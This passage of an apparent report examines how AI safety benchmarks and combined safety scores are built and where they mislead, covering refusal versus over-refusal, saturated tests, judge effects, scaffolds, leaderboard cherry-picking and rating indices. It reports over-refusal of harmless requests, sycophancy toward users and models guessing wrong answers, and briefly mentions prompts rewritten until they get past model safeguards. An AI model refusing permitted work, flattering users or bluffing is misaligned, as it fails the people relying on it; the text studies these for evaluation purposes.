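| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model trained for the job | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
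| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text-comparison model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase search | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | Phrase search | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models very similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused, so a model's HarmBench score is almost useless for predicting whether it tells the truth.

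Refusing every request, including harmless ones, can raise a model's average safety score. Suppose a suite has three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. A model that refuses 70% of the harmful requests and answers 80% of the harmless ones averages 72.5. A model that refuses everything is useless but averages 75. With one benchmark of each kind, the first model would average 75 and the second 50. The ranking therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the suite has, and often nobody chose those numbers with the ranking in mind.

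Models tend to show this trade-off, but they don't have to. With a correlation of −0.7, one score accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, so some models are clearly better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The three traits are less certain than the trade-off. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their data can't cleanly settle whether there are two traits or three, and that the names only summarise which benchmarks went together. In the table, each trait also matches one type of judge. Large language models score the benchmarks in one group, smaller specialised models score those in another, and phrase search scores those in the third. Do-Not-Answer is a list of harmful requests, so its grouping with TruthfulQA is odd. The three traits may partly reflect how the benchmarks were scored rather than different kinds of safety.

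A larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), makes this more plausible. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted similar rankings better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

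Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A concept such as bias may cover several loosely related behaviours, and good tests of each would then correlate weakly. They did find the same conflict between refusal and over-refusal using different software and a different selection of benchmarks, so that result looks solid.

### Tests that nearly every model passes

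A test is saturated when so many models do well on it that it no longer separates them. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) found saturation in HELM Safety, which reports a single average across five benchmarks. Four of the five test whether models refuse harmful requests. Across the 81 models they looked at, almost every model passed almost every item on three of those four, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%.

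Saturated tests can still catch failures. A score of 60% for a new model on one of these three would be a serious warning, and a developer can use them to check that an update hasn't broken anything. But they can't show which of two good models is safer. The differences between leading models on refusal come mainly from the fourth dataset, HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%.

Stewart and colleagues therefore asked whether HarmBench measures one attribute, which they call harmful refusal. Its 400 prompts are of three types. About half are direct requests, like the one for a phishing email. A quarter are contextual and come with a longer text, such as an email the model is asked to answer with a link to malicious software. The other quarter ask for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics.

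They hid a fifth of the pass-or-fail results, fitted statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. Their measure of accuracy can be converted into the probability that a statistical model typically gave to the actual result. This was 72% for the best version with a single trait and 77% for a version with a separate trait for each type of prompt, which did better in all five repetitions. So two AI models with the same HarmBench score can differ in what they refuse.

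Most of the problem seems to come from the copyright prompts. Whether a model reproduces a song depends largely on whether it memorised the song in training, which has little to do with whether it would help a criminal. The rest of HarmBench is, in practice, close to a test of one thing. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, separating direct from contextual requests still helped every time, but it raised the figure only from about 75% to 76%.

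Stewart and colleagues also compared developers. If HarmBench measured one attribute, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall ability to refuse should do equally well on every item, but on 13 items they didn't. When the researchers matched the models separately on each type of prompt, only one such item remained. One explanation is that the two companies' models are strict about different types of request, and the total score hides this. But the sample had only 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between developers. Google, which competes with both companies, funded the study and employs some of its authors. The code and data are public, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

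### Safety benchmarks that track reasoning

Some benchmarks labelled as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research lab Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The analysis didn't use any information about which benchmarks were meant to test safety, yet it found two main dimensions that matched what people would call safety and general reasoning.

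Most of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with the safety dimension. For six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests, including HarmBench, the correlations had absolute values between 0.84 and 0.91. HarmBench's copyright prompts were again the exception.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. In a BBQ-style example from Desai and colleagues, a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model with poor reading comprehension. In their data too, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model, so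 a company could announce progress on bias when its model had only improved at reading comprehension.

WMDP has the opposite problem. It asks about dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model scores as safer if it doesn't know the answers or refuses to give them. In Ai2's data, models that reasoned better did worse on WMDP. Dangerous knowledge is a legitimate thing to measure, since a model can't pass on what it doesn't know. But a more capable model will tend to look less safe on WMDP and safer on BBQ, even if its developer has done nothing about weapons or prejudice.

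Ai2 found two dimensions where Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three. These results are largely compatible, because the number of dimensions depends on which benchmarks are included. Ai2 included six reasoning tests and relatively few harmless requests, so reasoning was more likely to stand out than over-refusal. Ai2's models also all came out by March 2025, and newer ones might give different results. The disagreement with Desai and colleagues, who found that refusal benchmarks often agree poorly with each other, is more interesting. Ai2 took all its safety tests from a single suite, and such tests may be more alike than those that different groups designed and scored separately.

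### Outside testers make mistakes too

An outside tester has less reason than a developer to flatter a model, but its software can be just as faulty. Hugging Face ran a popular ranking of open models that included 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The scoring program expected each answer in a particular sentence and often marked correct answers wrong if they were phrased differently. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average score rose by 4.66 points when the company rescored all 3,751 submissions with a better program. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because those models usually put their answers in a box, which the old program couldn't read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

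This was a test of mathematics, where correct answers are relatively easy to identify. Hugging Face found the fault because models from the Chinese company Alibaba scored far below what Alibaba had reported. In that case, Alibaba's own results were a useful check on the third party's.

Government testers have had similar trouble. In late 2024, institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics benchmark on the same model and got different results. According to the forum post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, they traced the difference to token limits and how their programs read the answers.

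Gringras looked for similar effects in safety tests. He tested whether a model's safety score still holds when a developer builds the model into a scaffold, which is software that calls a model several times to complete one task. Before collecting data, he publicly registered his hypotheses and main analysis, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. He then gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers.

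Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average, each lowering the combined safety score by 0.8 points. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a task into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results.

Much of that drop may come from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split them up, the copies of the model working on the pieces usually no longer saw the options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions, four models regained between 40% and 91% of the lost points, but Llama 4 regained none. In a separate experiment, he asked the same questions with and without options. Without them, the share of answers that didn't flatter the user rose from 34% to 53%,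 and the score on BBQ rose from 94% to 99%. These gaps partly reflect scoring, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones.

Some models' scores also changed far more than the averages did. On questions that test sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce changed the average score by 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The average therefore would not help someone who wants to use Opus in such a scaffold.

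The choice of judge also affected the results. In an earlier version of the study, Gringras had used a simple program that detects refusals by keyword. He compared it with a language-model judge, and the keyword program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of his five exploratory findings. For example, it found information leaking in 39.3% of one set of sub-questions, while the language model found it in 4.4%.

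The study itself needed corrections. The forum post, which gives results as of February 2026, reports a gap of 16.2 points on BBQ between open and multiple-choice answers, but the October version reports 4.8. The post also lists Gemini as the most sycophantic of the six models, saying it resisted the user's opinion in only 6.0% of its answers. Gringras later dropped all 2,000 Gemini records on sycophancy because they came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone who quoted the February figure was probably blaming the wrong model. He also built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the map-reduce result holds without that model (a drop of 5.6 points).

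He reports all of this himself, which is a reason to trust the October figures more than those of a study that has never published a correction. But even this careful, pre-registered project with public code had a large error in a headline number for months. Less careful outside tests probably contain errors that nobody has found.

A ranking can also mislead when every answer is scored correctly, if developers can choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer, so it measures popularity, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard errors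 too high. Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking. Arena disputed several of the paper's conclusions and accepted some of its recommendations, according to the AI Research Center's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

### Rare and severe harms

Safety engineers usually think of risk as how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and finds that most measure neither very well. Of these, 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

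With a pass-or-fail score, a model that fails ten prompts out of 1,000 gets 99%, whether it wrote ten insulting jokes or ten sets of working instructions for a nerve agent. A developer could raise the score equally by fixing either kind of failure. Weighting failures by severity would help, but somebody would have to decide how many insulting jokes are as bad as one set of nerve agent instructions, a difficult judgment that benchmark developers avoid.

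The pass rate also leaves out how often people make harmful requests, so it doesn't measure the likelihood of harm. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a product built on it handles ten million conversations a day. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request, the model will fail about 200 times a day. If one in 10,000 does, it will fail about 20 times a day, though its benchmark score is the same. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark scores with estimates of how common each type of request is, and show that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in risk once these estimates are included.

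Few benchmarks are large enough to catch very rare failures. Of the benchmarks in the review, 68% test only single exchanges. A model would pass these single-exchange tests even if it gradually gives in to harmful requests over a long conversation, or takes a dangerous step in the middle of a long task with tools.

Most benchmarks also test only for problems their designers already had in mind. Yu and colleagues put 170 of the 210 (81%) in this category. Another 33 test for new forms of a known problem, for example by automatically rewriting prompts until one gets past the model's safeguards. Five cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues, such as what happens when a model is given data unlike its training data. Only two test for risks nobody had anticipated, partly because it is hard to write a scoring rule for a failure no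 one has thought of. Designers can at least list what their benchmarks leave out, but they do so for only 72 of the 210.

These figures give little-known and famous benchmarks equal weight, so they reflect which benchmarks researchers have built more than which ones people use. Developers and outside assessors do test for severe harms, using experts, long tasks and special access, but the results are much harder to compare across companies.

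### The case for public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are still the main way to compare models from different developers on equal terms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave 192 models the same prompts, with the same settings and judge for each benchmark. No collection of system cards offers a comparable test. Outsiders were also able to find the faults described above because they had access to the prompts, answers or scores, which they rarely have for a developer's private tests.

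The evidence is good enough to support narrow claims, such as that one model refuses more of HarmBench's direct requests than another under the same harness and judges. That claim doesn't depend on whether safety is one trait or three. If both models refuse around 80% of the 199 direct requests, it needs a gap of about eight points, or less if the tester compares them prompt by prompt. The claim is stronger if SORRY-Bench, a separate list of harmful requests with a different judge, ranks the two models in the same order, and the correlation of 0.89 suggests that it often will. Even then, the claim covers only the configuration the tester used.

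The conflict between refusal and over-refusal is also less of a problem when a tester reports both scores together. If one model refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than another, it is better at telling them apart, regardless of how much each kind of error matters. If it refuses more of both, which model is better depends on who will use it and for what. A hospital that wants frank answers about overdoses and a company that makes a homework app for children could reasonably choose different models based on the same scores.

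## How are scores from different tests put on one scale?

A buyer comparing eight models on six tests has 48 scores to read and would probably prefer one score per model. Several organisations therefore publish harmonised scores, which put results from different tests on a common scale so that readers can compare or combine them. The methods range from a plain average to a statistical model, and all involve choices that can change the ranking. No method can make up for a test that doesn't measure safety.

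### Which direction is safer?

In *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, explains that its Risk Index averages six tests of risky behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score at the time, 33.6. HELM Safety scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is safer, so a reader used to HELM could easily mistake 33.6 for a poor score.

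Subtracting the Risk Index from 100 and dividing the result by 100 makes it run in the same direction as HELM Safety. A score of 33.6, for example, becomes 0.66. This conversion aligns only the direction of the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.65 on the converted Risk Index and 0.96 on HELM Safety, and the gap means only that the two suites contain different tests.

A high score can also be good on one component of an index and bad on another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reprints the six Risk Index results for eight models, including results from a virology test labelled "Refusal". The published averages are correct only if a high score on this test counts as bad, and the Center for AI Safety describes the test as measuring how useful a model is at answering hazardous questions. A score of 100, which DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large both received, therefore presumably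 means that the model refused nothing. But the *AI Safety Index* describes the score as the rate at which models refuse such questions, which would make those two the most careful models in the table.

A reader who took the label literally and reversed that one row would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5, not Opus 4.7, is the safest model in the table. GPT-5.5's average would improve from 42.3 to 31.0, while Opus 4.7's would worsen from 34.8 to 37.4.

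### Simple averages

HELM Safety's headline number is a plain average. The Future of Life Institute retrieved these figures on November 3, 2025:

| HELM Safety | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| BBQ | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The two models are 58 points apart on HarmBench but only 14 points apart on average, because HarmBench has a fifth of the weight and the models score about the same on everything else. Grok-4's average of 0.84 looks respectable, so a reader who sees only the average would not guess how badly the model did on HarmBench, the one benchmark that still separates leading models.

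Giving benchmarks equal weight also means that a question counts for more if it comes from a shorter benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* lists 100 items for that benchmark, while HarmBench has 400. Each SimpleSafetyTests item, a blunt request that nearly every model refuses, therefore counts four times as much as a HarmBench prompt, and this ratio seems unlikely to be deliberate.

The gap is much larger on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 requests sorted by the risks that regulations and company policies mention. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores of 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for Grok-4, so the two models differ in "average safety" by 53 points on this suite, compared with 14 on the previous one.

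Averages can also hide large changes over time. By May 2026, xAI's newer Grok 4.3 had a HarmBench score of 0.91, up from Grok-4's 0.40. But the average rose only from 0.84 to 0.87, because the score on BBQ, the test of social bias, fell from 0.94 to 0.63.

The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the following averages, all from May 2026:

| Model | HELM Safety (higher is safer) | AIR-Bench (higher is safer) | Risk Index (lower is safer) |
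|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Each column has a different winner. Mistral comes last in all three, which is probably the safest conclusion to draw from the table.

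At least three of these averages have problems that show up only when one recomputes them. Gemini's HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out its BBQ score of 0.00, which would lower the average to 0.70. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would get about a third of them right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 0.96. The zero almost certainly means that the scoring program couldn't read the model's answers, so leaving it out is reasonable. But Mistral's average includes its BBQ score of 0.14, which is also well below chance. Leaving that score out too would raise Mistral's average from 0.67 to 0.81.

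Gemini's AIR-Bench average of 0.77 looks like an error. The model scored 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85 in the four risk categories that make up the benchmark, and an average can't be lower than all the scores it averages.

The third problem is that Qwen has no result on Agent Red Teaming, which measures how well a model resists attacks. Its Risk Index of 56.3 (lower is safer) therefore averages five tests, while the other models' indexes average six. Most models do badly on the missing test. On the five tests that all eight models took, DeepSeek averages 54.1 and Gemini 55.6, so both are safer than Qwen, although the published index ranks them below it. Qwen drops from fifth to seventh of eight in this comparison. The next section covers ways to estimate a missing score, but comparing models only on the tests they share requires no estimate.

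### Grades relative to a reference system

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, gives chatbots a grade instead of a number. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a system prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and a group of specialised models labels each response as violating the rules or not. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) gives the grading rule. It divides S, the percentage of responses that violate the rules, by the same percentage for a reference system to get a ratio, S*.

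MLCommons uses 12,000 private prompts in its official test. If the reference system violated the rules on 120 of them (1%, a made-up figure), the boundaries would be:

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less | 13 to 60 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 180 to 359 |
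| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 360 or more |

Ghosh and colleagues take the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and use the worse of their two scores as the reference. This guarantees that at least two small open models get Good or better, however unsafe they are in absolute terms.

Only the Excellent grade has a fixed standard, and no system came close to it when the paper appeared. The other grades depend on how a system compares with a reference score, which can change. A system that violates the rules 1% of the time is Good if the reference is also 1%. If better small models bring the reference down to 0.6%, the same system becomes Fair, and at 0.3% it becomes Poor. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, since they want expectations to rise as the technology improves, but it makes a grade hard to interpret without the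 date and the reference score. Each hazard category also has its own reference score, so a Good for privacy may allow many more violations than a Good for weapons.

A system can also get the wrong grade because the automatic judge makes mistakes. MLCommons tuned the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless responses. The same bias affects the reference system, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, which reduces the effect on grades but doesn't remove it. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. A system with a true violation rate of 0.5%, against 1% for the reference, should get a ratio of 0.5 and a grade of Very Good. Its measured rate would be about 1.5% against 2%, a ratio of 0.75, which is only Good. False alarms push every ratio towards 1, making good systems look worse than they are and bad ones look better. Even a system with no violations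 would have a measured rate of 1% and could not be Excellent.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a system's margin of error can span several grades. MLCommons keeps the rule for combining the judges' labels secret so that developers can't tune their models to it. This secrecy seems sensible for a benchmark that buyers may rely on, but it makes the error rate harder for outsiders to check.

The current version of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, is 1.0, with public results in English and French. MLCommons also has a draft benchmark, Jailbreak v0.5, for how much a system's safety falls when someone attacks it. The draft covers open-weight models but doesn't name them. MLCommons advises users not to rely solely on AILuminate for safety assessments.

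### Weighted indices

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. It is an index of ability, with little in it about safety, but it is a good example of weighting because the firm publishes every weight. In version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each of four categories counts for 25%:

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
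|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience accuracy 10%, AA-Omniscience non-hallucination 5%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and its hallucination score is the closest thing in the index to a measure of honesty. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. This share is the "hallucination rate", and the index uses 1 minus the rate.

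In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guesses 59% of the time when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the index, this difference is worth 0.05 × 55, or 2.75 points out of 100, which a model could make up by scoring 18 points higher on FrontierCode. Someone who wants a programmer might accept that exchange, but someone who wants to look up drug doses probably shouldn't. Neither can tell from the total score that it took place.

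The firm sets the weights by judgement and changes them. VentureBeat reported that in version 4 of the index, accuracy and hallucination each counted for 6.25%. At that weight, the same 55-point difference would have been worth 3.4 points. Accuracy now counts for twice as much as hallucination.

Test versions have to match as well. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October, the firm switched to version 1.1 of the test and removed questions that had become too easy. The 51% and the 59% therefore come from different sets of questions, and the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI's newer model guesses more.

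Even within one test, the choice of formula can change how models rank. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is essentially the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, with 79% of answers correct. This implies that about 12% were wrong, out of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate must be about 57%, which is about as bad as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, 8%, which it can only have achieved by declining to answer most of what it didn't know.

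AA-Briefcase needs another conversion because its results are Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head comparisons and have no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which the firm fixes at 1,000, gets 0.25, which is worth 3.75 index points. A lead of 90 Elo points, about what GPT-6 Astra had over its predecessor in September, is worth less than 0.7 index points. The firm freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, which keeps old totals stable, but the rating on the website can keep changing.

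Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of language model designs, ran into this when he recalculated the firm's category scores and found small differences from the official totals. He now copies the official total and records the date and index version. He keeps version 4.3.2 scores separate from 5.0 scores, and enters N/A for any model without a published 5.0 total, even if he has an older score for it. If a test result is missing, he leaves the whole category blank, but he records a reported zero as zero. Rules like these would have prevented some of the confusion over the HELM Safety averages.

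His gallery also lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0, which doesn't show that the model scored 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science.

### Latent scales

Averaging scores is fair only if all the models took the same tests. This becomes impossible over long periods because old tests get too easy and new ones are too hard for old models. For example, an early GPT model and its much better successor would both score 0% on today's hardest mathematics problems.

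Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this with a method similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. They assume that each model has a "latent" ability, which can't be observed directly, and estimate it from whatever scores exist. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR's study of research speed at Anthropic relied on a version of it.

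The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability, which is the number Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

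If a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 ECI points for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

These numbers are enough to compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. Solving the formula for C gives:

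C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

Both models come out at about 150. In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, using all the scores it has.

The same formula also shows why percentage points aren't equal steps. On WeirdML, going from 50% to 52% takes 1.0 ECI point, while going from 95% to 97% takes 6.6. The second step is bigger because the model has to eliminate two in five of its remaining errors, compared with one in 25 for the first. In a plain average, the two improvements count the same.

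Small differences near the top are not very reliable, though. If scores on a benchmark typically scatter by 10 percentage points around the middle of the range, Epoch AI's statistical model assumes a scatter of about 4 points at 95%. Because the curve is much flatter there, those 4 points on WeirdML correspond to about 11 ECI points, while the 10-point scatter in the middle corresponds to about 5. The step from 95% to 97%, which is worth 6.6 ECI points, is therefore well within the noise of a single score. A few wrong answer keys could also produce a difference of that size. Epoch AI includes an AI model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where tests are most informative.

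The zero and the size of a point on the ECI scale are both arbitrary. Adding 40 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the formula's predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point lead is half the distance between those two models. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 165 does not mean that a model is 10% more capable than GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for other models, but not for these two, because their scores are fixed by definition.

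Ho and colleagues tried to give the scale a more practical meaning by comparing it with METR's time horizons. Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, more than most single benchmarks did. The comparison is useful, but a figure in hours converted from a capability score is an estimate based on another estimate.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say outright that this isn't true and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their data include clear exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The overall scale would therefore be a poor guide for a buyer who needs a model to read maps.

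The paper also used only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations, and many of them came from outside sources with different test setups. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the authors, so it helped create a scale that ranks its own models. However, the code is public, and the ranking broadly matches what users say about the models.

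One could build a safety scale in the same way, but assuming a single trait would be much harder to defend, because one trait explained less than half of the differences in UK AISI's study of safety benchmarks. The builder would also have to judge whether a stricter model is safer, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

### Expert grades

Much of what matters for safety, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or who can halt a release, doesn't come as a score. The Future of Life Institute handles this by asking experts to grade companies. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they were assigned to review.

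The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score. It then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text. The table is probably right, because Anthropic's 2.66 got a C+ even though it is closer to a B− (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). The institute must therefore be rounding down, which puts 2.28 just short of a C+. The error is minor, but that 0.02 decides whether a headline can report that OpenAI's grade fell since the winter. The step from F to D− is also worth 0.7, about twice as much as any other step, so one reviewer's choice between those two grades has an unusually large effect on the scores of the companies at the bottom.

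Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain however they liked, which let them take account of things that the designers of a fixed formula might not have foreseen. In the domain on current harms, Alibaba's Qwen model had the best HELM Safety average, but Alibaba got a C− and Anthropic got a B−. The reviewers had also considered incidents, privacy and military use, and they noted that good benchmark scores can coexist with serious harm.

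But nobody outside the panel can tell how much each indicator counted. For example, the reviewers had the faulty Gemini averages, and outsiders can't find out whether these affected Google's grade. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so a domain score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. There may be good reasons to protect reviewers from pressure, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names.

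Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, took a more rigid approach to part of the same problem by rating 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria with fixed weights. Experts still have to judge each criterion, but an outsider who has the ratings and weights can recompute the total and try other weights. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own domain on safety frameworks and left the scoring to its reviewers.

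The choice of indicators also reflects values. Companies can improve their standing on information sharing by answering the institute's own survey, or by endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that call has reason to discount the grade somewhat. A lack of public evidence also lowers a grade, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

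Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. Since the winter edition, the institute has added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect worse behaviour, the new indicators, a stricter new reviewer, or a mix of these.

### What a harmonised score should publish

Readers can check a combined score only if the publisher gives them six things: the raw scores, the conversion, the weights, the version, the coverage and the uncertainty. For the HELM Safety comparison between GPT-5 and Grok-4, this would take only a few lines:

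| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | GPT-5: 0.98, 1.00, 0.97, 0.99, 0.97; Grok-4: 0.40, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97 |
| Conversion | None needed, as all five run from 0 to 1 and higher is safer |
| Weights | One fifth for each benchmark, whatever its number of prompts |
| Version | HELM release 1.16.0, retrieved November 3, 2025 |
| Coverage | Both models have all five scores |
| Uncertainty | No margin of error published |

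Raw scores are the most important item, because a reader who has them can redo almost everything else. The errors in the May 2026 averages were found this way. The equivalent for AILuminate would be the violation rates of both the system and the reference, shown next to the grade, and for an expert panel, the anonymous grades.

When publishers explain how they convert scores, they should say whether a higher or lower score is better on each component test and list any cut-offs, such as the limits that Artificial Analysis puts on Elo ratings. They have to give the versions of the component tests as well as the index, since either can change without the other. They should also state how many of the tests each model took, and apply the same rule to every model's missing and broken results.

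Publishers leave out uncertainty more often than any other item, though Epoch AI reports intervals. Some of the uncertainty comes from sampling. For Grok-4, the limited number of prompts in HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests alone could add a margin of up to about 1.4 points to the HELM Safety average. That margin is small compared with a gap of 14 points, but larger than the gap between the top two models in May 2026.

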